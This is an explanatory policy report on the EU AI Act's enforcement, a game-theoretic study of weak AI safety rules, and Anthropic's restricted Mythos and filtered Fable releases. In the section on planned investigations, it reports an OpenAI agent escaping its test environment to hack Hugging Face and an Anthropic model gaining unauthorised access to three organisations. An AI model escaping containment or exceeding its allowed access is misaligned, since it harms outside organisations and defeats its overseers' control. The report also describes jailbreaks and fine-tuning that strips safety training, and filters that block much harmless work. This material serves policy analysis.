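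More summaries had appeared by the time enforcement began. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, reported finding 39 and judged that another 20 models lacked one. It graded 38 of the summaries, and the averages were mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many developers named Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, without giving the version, and none listed the websites they had crawled. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which the group found a summary.

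The count of 20 depends partly on how one reads the law. For instance, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The group acknowledged that OpenAI might not need a separate summary for Sol if it was built on Luna and did not differ significantly from it. The group also had trouble finding some summaries, so it may have missed a few.

These summaries are also different from the documents that product makers receive. They are meant largely to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and a developer could publish a vague summary but give its customers a detailed technical file. Outsiders can't easily check, because the Act doesn't require developers to publish the documents for product makers. The summaries are therefore only weak evidence that those documents lack detail, although the Mistral example also suggests that they do.

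The documents probably save a product maker time on technical integration, where details such as input sizes and software versions are useful even in a short file. They help much less with the risk assessment, which depends on the particular product. A product maker that thinks its supplier has broken the rules can complain to the AI Office through a dedicated channel. The AI Office treats complaints as confidential, but a small firm may still hesitate to report a company whose model it can't easily replace.

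### What the Commission can do to a model

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, obtain access to their models for evaluation and require corrective measures. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

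*Article 93* of the Act gives the European Commission the power that matters most to product makers, which is to request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The AI Office may first hold talks with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case. Agreed changes therefore seem more likely than a recall, though they could still alter how the model behaves in existing products.

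The Commission has not yet recalled a model, so the effect on products is partly guesswork. Under the Act, withdrawing an AI system stops further supply, while recalling it also aims to take systems already in use out of service. If the same meanings apply to models, the Milan firm might keep its existing access after a withdrawal but would lose it after a recall.

The software would then stop ranking applicants as soon as the developer closed its API to EU customers, unless the firm had another model ready. Article 93 does not guarantee product makers a transition period. Connecting a second model might take a day, but the firm would need to test the new model's rankings, and from December 2027 it would also have to update its risk assessment and technical documentation. Meanwhile, employers who were hiring would have to read the applications themselves or use another product.

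An open-weight model would be harder to recall, because the developer could ask the firm to stop using it but could not switch off a copy running on the firm's own computers. Article 93 covers requests to the model's provider, so it is unclear what the Commission could do about copies that product makers already had. The firm might be able to keep its software running, but its customers would probably be reluctant to use a model that the EU had recalled for safety reasons.

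### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first major test of these powers concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent (an AI system that can carry out tasks by itself) escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

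On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

It is unclear whether the Act covers the two incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority because both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

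The Commission's guidelines support a broad reading. They treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, count the developer's later versions as the same model, and require risk assessment throughout. The Act also requires developers to notify the Commission once they know that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. At least one duty can therefore apply before release, which is hard to reconcile with a full exemption for that period.

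Whether the exemption applies depends largely on which models were involved. If a company was testing a model it already sold in the EU, the exemption would be difficult to use, since it covers only activity before a model reaches the market. The lawyers' argument would be strongest for a model that never went on sale. The hardest case would be a model that was unreleased during the incident but came out later, because the Commission's view of a model's life conflicts with the wording of the exemption. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

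The timing of the incident could also affect any fine. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The Commission has said it will fine developers that were not fully compliant on 2 August 2026, so to fine OpenAI it may need to show that the weaknesses behind the incident continued after that date.

Opening an investigation would not by itself restrict either company's models, so product makers could keep using them. If the Commission's interpretation is upheld, developers may need stricter controls on their internal tests, and some models could be released later in every market.

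## Whether to regulate the developer or the product maker

The EU AI Act places duties on both developers and product makers, but a legislature could regulate only one of them. The choice matters because each firm's work on safety depends partly on what it expects the other to do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used game theory to study this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. They found that a weak safety rule on product makers alone can make products less safe than no rule. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in July 2026, according to Yildirim (2026) in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*.

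### How the model works

The model has one developer and one product maker, and each tries to maximise its own profit. Events happen in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the finished product or both.
2. The firms agree how to split the revenue, unless the split is already fixed.
3. The developer builds the model and chooses its performance and safety.
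4. The product maker adapts the model and can improve both.
5. The firms sell the product and share the revenue.

Either firm can pull out, in which case both earn nothing.

Performance and safety are each a single number that starts at zero. Revenue rises in proportion to both. Costs rise with the square of the improvement, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost. In the full model, work on safety can also make performance cheaper or more expensive to improve.

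The argument is easier to follow if we consider only safety. The developer's model has safety β₀, and the finished product has safety β₁. The developer gets a share δ of the revenue, and the product maker gets the rest.

developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

product maker's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each firm.

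The product maker moves last, so the calculation starts with its decision. It adds safety until the next unit would cost as much as it earns. An extra unit earns it (1 − δ)r and costs 2c₁(β₁ − β₀), so it adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁. That amount doesn't depend on how much safety the developer added, so any safety the developer adds also raises the safety of the finished product. By the same reasoning, the developer adds δr/2c₀.

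If *r*, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally, each firm adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50. Each earns 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25², or about 0.188.

### Why a weak rule can backfire

Suppose the regulator then requires the finished product to reach a safety of at least 0.40. The product already reaches 0.50, but the rule changes what happens if the developer does no safety work.

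Without the rule, if the developer did no safety work, the product maker would still add only 0.25 and the developer would earn 0.125. The developer earns more, 0.188, by doing its part. With the rule, the product maker would have to add the full 0.40 itself before it could sell anything. It would earn 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.40², or 0.04, which is still better than not selling. The developer would earn 0.20 without spending anything on safety. Because this is more than 0.188, it stops its safety work, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

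When the product maker does only what the law requires, extra work by the developer only reduces the product maker's costs and doesn't make the product safer. The developer therefore does just enough to keep the product maker in business, which in this example means doing nothing.

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. At 0.50 or above, the product can't be less safe than it was without the rule. Laufer and colleagues proved that a range of harmful minimums exists for every revenue split in which both firms get a share, and found that the range is wider when the developer's share is larger. The result also holds when the firms choose performance as well as safety, as long as each would invest in both without a rule.

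Letting the firms negotiate doesn't solve the problem. In one of the paper's examples, the minimum is 0.49 and the firms choose the split that maximises their combined profit. The developer's share rises from 50% to about 88%, which gives it a reason to keep adding 0.245. The product maker also adds 0.245 and makes no profit, and the product is still slightly less safe than before. A real product maker would probably refuse such a deal, but in the paper the minimum can also backfire under two bargaining methods that take more account of the worse-off firm.

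In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares regulating only the product maker to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers may relax their checks because they know the restaurants have to inspect the food.

### When a rule leaves both firms better off

The next table uses the same costs and equal split. The first and last rows are examples from the paper, and the others follow from its formulas.

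| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Product maker adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Product maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Product: 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Product: 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Model: 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Model: 0.50; product: 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

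When the regulator sets a high enough minimum for both firms, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises by a third. The firms could in theory agree to this without a law, but the product maker would have a reason to break the agreement. Once the developer had added its 0.50, the product maker could earn 0.313 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.250 by keeping the agreement. The developer would then earn 0.125, less than if it had never made the agreement. The developer can foresee this, so it doesn't add the 0.50. A law that binds both firms removes the problem, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

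A strict rule on the product maker alone can achieve the same safety, but the developer then takes all the profit. If the minimum safety level for the product were above 2.00, the two firms could not both cover their costs, so there would be no product. A rule on the developer alone never backfires in this model, though it reduces the developer's profit. The headline of Yildirim's article is too broad, because the harm comes from weak rules that fall mainly on product makers.

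### How realistic the assumptions are

In the model, customers pay more for a safer product. If they didn't, neither firm would do any safety work without a rule, so a weak rule could not make things worse. The firms would also not profit from a stronger one. Arbel (2026) notes in *Catalytic Regulation* that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge from its safety campaign. A hospital might well pay more for software that makes fewer mistakes in clinical notes. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help strangers build weapons. A weak rule therefore seems more likely to backfire for the kinds of safety that customers notice.

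Competition between developers would probably reduce the problem. In the example with a minimum of 0.40, the product maker loses almost four-fifths of its profit when the developer stops its safety work, so it would switch to a developer that still did its share if it could identify one. Laufer and colleagues leave competition to future research.

A developer also usually supplies many industries, and a rule may cover only one of them. Suppose it supplies ten identical product makers, with the same costs and equal split as before. Because it earns revenue from all ten, it invests more in safety, and each product reaches a safety of 2.75. If the law requires 2.70 from one of them, the developer cuts its contribution from 2.50 to 2.25. The regulated product becomes about 2% less safe, while the other nine become 9% less safe because their makers aren't required to make up the difference. For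 example, a weak rule for medical software could in principle make an unregulated tutoring app less safe.

Treating safety as a single number is a bigger simplification. It implies that the product maker can do any safety work the developer leaves undone, perhaps at a higher cost. In practice, a maker of clinical software can check its summaries against patient records, but it can't easily find flaws inherited from the original AI model. If the developer cuts its work on those flaws, the finished product might pass the regulator's tests and still be less safe than the paper's model predicts.

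The regulator also has to know whether its minimum is weak, which depends on how safe the product would have been without a rule. The economist Roland Fryer points out that regulators often can't see a company's true costs or its day-to-day behaviour. He describes companies that gave up hiring algorithms because of the legal risk, even though the algorithms had produced more meritocratic results than human judgment alone. A rule on uses can therefore also backfire by leading companies to abandon a product altogether. A minimum can also become weak if ordinary products improve and the regulator doesn't raise it.

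Finally, the model assumes that firms always obey the rule. The developer in the first example stops its safety work because it expects the product maker to reach 0.40. If the product maker might ignore the rule and add only 0.25, stopping benefits the developer only if it is at least 83% sure that the product maker will comply. Poor enforcement can prevent a weak rule from backfiring, but it also undermines a good one. In the last row of the table, the product maker could earn an extra 0.063 by breaking the rule. If the regulator caught one violation in ten, removing that gain would take a fine of about 0.63, which is more than the firm's entire revenue from the product.

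Laufer says the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. It gives a reason to expect developers to cut back on safety, but the size of the effect in practice is unknown. Researchers could look for the effect by comparing developers' safety spending before and after a rule on product makers, if developers would share the figures.

### Firms that modify a model

In Laufer and colleagues' model, a product maker can only make the product safer, but they acknowledge that real product makers can also make it less safe, especially when the developer has released the AI model's parameters. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines what regulators could do about this. It focuses on firms and individuals that fine-tune a model or build software around it that extends what it can do, and excludes firms that use a model unchanged.

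A modification can increase risk by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards. For example, the developer might train a model to refuse questions about obtaining chemical weapons, and another firm's fine-tuning could undo that training. The firm might do this deliberately, or by accident while improving the model for a legitimate purpose. Either way, a dangerous version would be in use even though the developer had complied with every rule that applied to it.

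Regulating these firms directly is difficult because they are numerous, spread across many countries, and range from individuals to large corporations. If a test for dangerous capabilities cost €50,000 and 10,000 firms each modified one model a year (both numbers are invented), testing every modified model would cost €500 million a year, even though most of the changes would probably be harmless. A large company could afford the test much more easily than a start-up could. Many of these firms also know too little about the original model to judge the effects of their changes.

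Williams and colleagues compare three approaches.

| Approach | What it could involve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the firms that modify models | Testing for new dangerous capabilities; reporting risks and incidents | Burden on many small firms |
| Make developers reduce the risk from modifications | Stronger safeguards; limits on what others may change | Developers can't foresee every change and may restrict too much |
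| Add no new regulation | Voluntary guidance; clearer rules on who is liable for harm | May not be enough |

They recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both groups. Any regulation of developers should then include some duties to reduce the risk from modifications. Governments should also watch how firms modify models, and be ready to regulate firms that could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

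The second approach is easiest to apply when a firm fine-tunes a model through the developer's API. The developer can check the training data, test the modified model and refuse to run it. It can't do any of this once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, so its safeguards would have to survive further training. The approach could also hurt legitimate product makers. A developer that faces penalties for dangerous modifications may stop offering fine-tuning for its best model, and a company that relied on that fine-tuning would have to use a weaker model.

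Direct regulation would need a way to identify the risky firms. The EU's compute threshold could miss a firm that removes a model's safeguards with very little training. If the rule instead depended on what the modified model can do, someone would have to evaluate the model to know whether the rule applied.

These recommendations fit the game-theoretic results fairly well. Voluntary guidance does not force a product maker to make up the difference if the developer cuts back, so the developer has less to gain from cutting back. Regulating developers first also avoids backfiring, at least in the game-theoretic model. A light duty on every firm that modifies an AI model would be riskier, because developers might take it as a reason to do less.

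### Whether to regulate uses instead

Some governments have preferred to regulate how people use AI instead of regulating the models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this idea in British policy. A 2022 UK government paper proposed to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself" and to rely on existing regulators.

There are good reasons for this approach. The same model can write a party invitation and rank job applicants, but a mistake in the ranking could keep someone from getting a job. Regulators of medicine or finance already know what goes wrong in their fields and what evidence to ask for. They can also test a product on a specific task, such as summarising a consultation accurately. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) notes that policymakers designed many of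 their tools for AI with one specific task. A general-purpose model has no such task, so rules on models often rely on rough substitutes such as training compute.

Regulating uses also puts the burden of compliance where the risk arises. A rule that delays the model itself delays both a recruitment firm and a coding tool that would use it. If the rules applied to uses instead, the recruitment firm would have to comply with rules on recruitment, while the coding tool could adopt the new model on the day it came out.

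Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, favour regulating whoever is best placed to prevent a particular harm. For a biased hiring tool, that would often be the product maker or the employer. Laufer objects to looking for a single best actor, because a duty on one firm can change what the others do. Even so, the product maker would need duties of its own, such as testing the finished product.

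The UK government itself recognised that separate regulators might contradict one another or impose overlapping requirements. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, concern grew that regulating how AI is used would not be enough. The government set up the AI Safety Institute to monitor the risks from advanced models but did not regulate their development. A new government promised in 2024 to regulate development but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote their paper. They propose creating a regulator for the most advanced AI development and updating laws on particular problems such as discrimination.

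The Hugging Face hack and the attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States that summer are harder to address by regulating only uses. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the public did not yet have access to the models involved. A rule on uses would have had no product maker or customer to cover. Laws against hacking might still apply, but they mostly deal with the damage afterwards and don't set safety rules for a developer's tests.

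Rules on uses are also weak against people who intend to cause harm. Someone planning a chemical attack is already breaking the law and is unlikely to obey a rule about AI. A developer can make the attack harder by training the model to refuse, adding a safety filter or limiting who has access. But these measures may also affect customers who pose no danger, such as a chemistry teacher whose question the filter blocks.

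## Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5: one model released in two versions

In April 2026 Anthropic released its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, because it thought the model too dangerous to sell to everyone. Nine weeks later it put a successor on general sale, with safety filters that blocked most cybersecurity and biology work. Anthropic seems to have made both decisions itself, though it was in regular contact with the US government. The filters let most customers have the model sooner, but security firms and biologists had to wait much longer.

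### From Project Glasswing to general release

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but it was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws that let attackers break into software) and writing exploits (code that uses those flaws). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the example of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic wanted the makers of important software to fix such flaws before attackers had a similar model.

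It therefore started Project Glasswing on 7 April with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Cloud customers needed permission too. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced the same day that the model was available on Amazon's platform, but only as part of Glasswing.

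On 28 May Anthropic said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and would release models of this class to all customers within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 2 June it invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for general release. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described the safeguards as robust enough. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the final tests finished in the week between them.

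The first partners had a model of this class 63 days before everyone else, counting from the April announcement. Many had already been using it for several weeks when it was announced, so their real lead may have been about three months. The organisations invited in June had a lead of a week at most, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

The 63-day wait applies only to work that the filters allowed. The wait was longer for other work, even without counting the part of June when Fable 5 was offline because of an export-control order.

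| Type of work | When any customer could use a Mythos-class model for it | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Most coding and office work | 9 June, with Fable 5 | 63 |
| Everyday health and biology questions | 7 August, after a change to the filter | 122 |
| Searching source code for vulnerabilities | By 10 September, with Fable 5.1 | At most 156 |
| Writing exploits or simulating attacks | Still blocked in Fable 5.1 | No end date |
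| Professional biology research | Still blocked in Fable 5.1 | No end date |

### How one model became two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same trained model. Glasswing partners could upgrade from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, which has no cybersecurity filters, while the public got Fable 5 with all of them. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists access with the biology and chemistry filters removed but the cybersecurity filters left on. The two versions cost customers the same.

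Fable 5's filters check each request for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. If a filter detects one of these, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic considered this much better for users than a refusal, but a company building a product on Fable 5 would need to test its software with Opus 4.8 too.

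Anthropic made an exception for some requests related to developing competing AI models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted Anthropic's explanation that Fable 5 would give less effective answers to these requests without switching models or telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A product maker could notice a switch to Opus 4.8 and work around it, but would have trouble telling a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake.

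The filters also block many requests that Anthropic believes are harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a "safety margin". A filter designed to block only risky requests would let some dangerous ones through by mistake, so Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

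The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the point where the filter starts blocking, so with a wide margin they may reach only harmless material.

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful answers. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test, and Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible.

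With Fable 5, Anthropic also added a contract term requiring all requests and answers to be stored for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' cloud platforms, so that it could investigate attacks and filtering errors. A business whose contracts forbade such storage could not use the model, even if the filters never affected its work. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic relaxed the requirement for eligible customers.

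### What the filters cost legitimate users

Anthropic reported that the filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct interventions, so it is not a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the filters blocked. It also doesn't show how the interventions were spread among customers.

As an invented example, suppose customers hold 10,000 sessions and the filters intervene in 400 of them, or 4%. If security specialists hold 200 of those sessions and trigger a filter every time, their rate is 100%, while everyone else's is about 2%. A maker of security software could easily find Fable 5 useless for its main purpose while most other customers hardly noticed the filters. In Anthropic's own tests, the filters stopped Fable from making any progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks.

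Comparing the two versions on the same test gives a better idea of how much the filters lower performance. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The underlying model is the same, so the filters probably account for most of the 5.1-percentage-point difference. The earlier Fable 5 scored 42.0%, while Opus 5, which Anthropic markets as less capable overall, scored 52.3%. Opus 5 is newer, so the filters may not explain that whole gap.

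For some security work, Opus 5 became a better choice than the more capable Fable 5. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July with filters that the company expected to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, SecurityWeek reported. Customers could use Opus 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 did not allow. Fable 5.1 later allowed this too, but it still passed requests for exploits and penetration tests (simulated attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) to Opus models.

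Fable 5's most restrictive filter applied to biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because harmful and useful research can look alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure medicine, from a toxic component of snake venom. Anthropic chose to restrict biologists at launch because it estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

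The filter also affected people who were not doing research. Someone who asked Fable 5 to interpret a blood test or explain a symptom, or a doctor with a clinical question, could get an answer from the older model instead. During the summer Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to review them and retrained the filter. On 7 August it announced that the retrained filter made about 85% fewer biology-related interventions than the old one in its tests.

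Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still sent to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In June it had said that some biomedical researchers and companies could join its special access programme within weeks. By the time it released Fable 5.1, it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, but most academic biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus models.

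The published improvements are hard to interpret because Anthropic describes them in different ways. It first said that all biology-related interventions fell by 85%, but later applied that figure to interventions on harmless elementary questions. For cybersecurity, it reported both 60% fewer false positives and about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool. Some of that fall came from a decision to allow vulnerability searches, so not all of it was due to the filter getting better at recognising harmless requests.

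### Why the EU's cybersecurity agency waited until September

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had the longest well-documented wait of any organisation Anthropic had agreed to admit. The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was 93 days after the first partners got Mythos 5, which matches the three months Euronews reported. The wait was 156 days if counted from April, when the first partners got access to Mythos Preview.

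Anthropic had agreed to give the agency access at the end of May, after four or five meetings with the Commission and a visit by EU officials to San Francisco. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reported that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank had also pressed for access, because the model was finding flaws in software that European banks used. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model, as heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* noted, and some British financial institutions had access.

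Part of the remaining delay came from negotiations over security on the European side, according to a source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The US export controls then restricted foreign access to Mythos in mid-June. On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, but only for a set of US organisations. None of the parties has said how much each cause contributed to the delay.

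ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that the agency had also received an earlier OpenAI security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. ENISA could evidently arrange access quickly in some circumstances, so European procedures are a weaker explanation for the whole three-month wait. But it may have been able to reuse terms it had already agreed with OpenAI, and the June export controls applied only to Anthropic's models.

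European pressure may have shortened the wait. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access. According to IAPP, a Commission spokesman said the Commission would make sure it got access if necessary once its powers under the AI Act began in August. The Commission confirmed ENISA's access less than six weeks after those powers took effect, but has not said whether they were the reason. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not yet use, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

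### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI released its models in the opposite order. GPT-5.5 went to the public on 23 April and GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security teams on 7 May, according to Machine Herald's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders* (2026). The security version had fewer safeguards so that defenders could study malware and find bugs. Ordinary software companies therefore did not have to wait for a restricted programme to finish before building on GPT-5.5, whereas they did with Anthropic's Mythos-class models.

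OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised the restricted release of Mythos a month before his own company's programme began. By June both companies sold a filtered model to the public and a less restricted one to vetted customers. Their timing may have differed because of the models as well as company policy, since Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a large advance in hacking ability and did not yet trust its filters.

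OpenAI also restricted GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, which GovAI counted among the limited releases of early 2026. Some life scientists therefore had a specialised OpenAI model before Anthropic announced its biology programme. Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, but GPT-Rosalind was a separate product for one field, so restricting it did not delay a general-purpose model for everyone else.

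### Which decisions were Anthropic's own

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Limiting Mythos Preview to selected partners | Anthropic, while in discussions with US officials |
| Releasing Fable 5 with broad filters | Anthropic |
| Suspending both models in June, then adding a filter that blocked more harmless coding requests | Anthropic, in response to the US export-control order |
| Restoring Mythos 5 to US organisations first | Anthropic, with US government approval |
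| Relaxing the biology filter in August | Anthropic |
| Offering Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations at first | Anthropic, in coordination with the US government |

The first two decisions account for the 63-day interval, so counting it as a delay caused by regulation would be wrong. Fortune (2026) also reported that Anthropic was concerned unrestricted access could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Anthropic may still have acted partly to avoid stricter government action, but its public statements don't establish whether it did.

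The US government's role grew after the launch. Anthropic had planned from the start to expand access to Mythos 5 "in consultation with" the government. After June, foreign organisations had to wait while Anthropic coordinated their access with the government. A European company that could not get Mythos 5.1 might not know whether Anthropic or the government was responsible.

### Whether restricted access is fair

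The main argument for restricting access is that it gave defenders time. In June Anthropic expected other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without good safeguards. Anthropic's first 50 or so partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, which took longer to check and fix than to find. Releasing an unfiltered model to everyone in April would have let attackers search for the same flaws while the partners were still checking and fixing them.

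Restricted access can also protect people who never use the model. Anthropic chose partners whose software many others rely on. It estimated that for most partners in the June group, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a small hospital benefits as soon as it installs the update. Simon Willison, who has no role in the programme, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

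But choosing partners by the number of people an attack could affect favours large companies, and all 11 named launch partners were based in the United States. The later group was more international, but Anthropic had invited only about 200 organisations by June, while it thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. Microsoft's access would not help a regional hospital check any software it writes itself.

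The restriction also affects competition between security companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with access could learn the model's strengths and design products around them, while an equally trustworthy competitor had to wait. In Europe, BNP Paribas and the French developer Mistral began working on an alternative.

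In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026), Anthropic announced that its own scanning product, Claude Security, could now use Mythos 5. This let more defenders benefit from the model without direct access to it. Customers can scan their own code and receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they can't ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic was also working with other security companies to put Mythos 5 in their products, but those products were not ready. Anthropic's own product therefore had the model first, and Anthropic also decides which of its competitors can use the model.

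Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, depending on their work. This gives smaller firms a clearer way to get access than the original invitations did, although Anthropic still decides whom to accept. The latest version, described on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, is still available only to organisations the company has vetted.

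## The export-control order that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to the model without a licence. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it cut off all of them, and Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. The US government had never used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

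| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the order |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | −3 |
| 12 June | Commerce Department sends the order; Anthropic suspends both models | 0 |
| 26 June | Commerce Department lets listed US organisations use Mythos 5 again | 14 |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models | 18 |
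| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | 19 |

Fable 5 was unavailable for most of its first three weeks. The order clearly caused the interruption, since customers were already using the model.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed an "individually-validated license" to supply either model to any foreign destination or foreign person. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy Bloomberg had seen.

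Two weeks of talks followed. The letter of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations but left Fable 5 blocked, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Officials could check these organisations but not the hundreds of millions of people who had access to Fable 5, which may explain why the version with fewer safeguards came back first.

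### Why Americans lost access too

Under US export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, wherever they live. The term covered an engineer in California on a temporary work visa, as well as some of Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because an IP address indicates a user's rough location, not their citizenship. The company could perhaps have built a passport check for American customers, but not in one evening, and a mistake could have led to prosecution.

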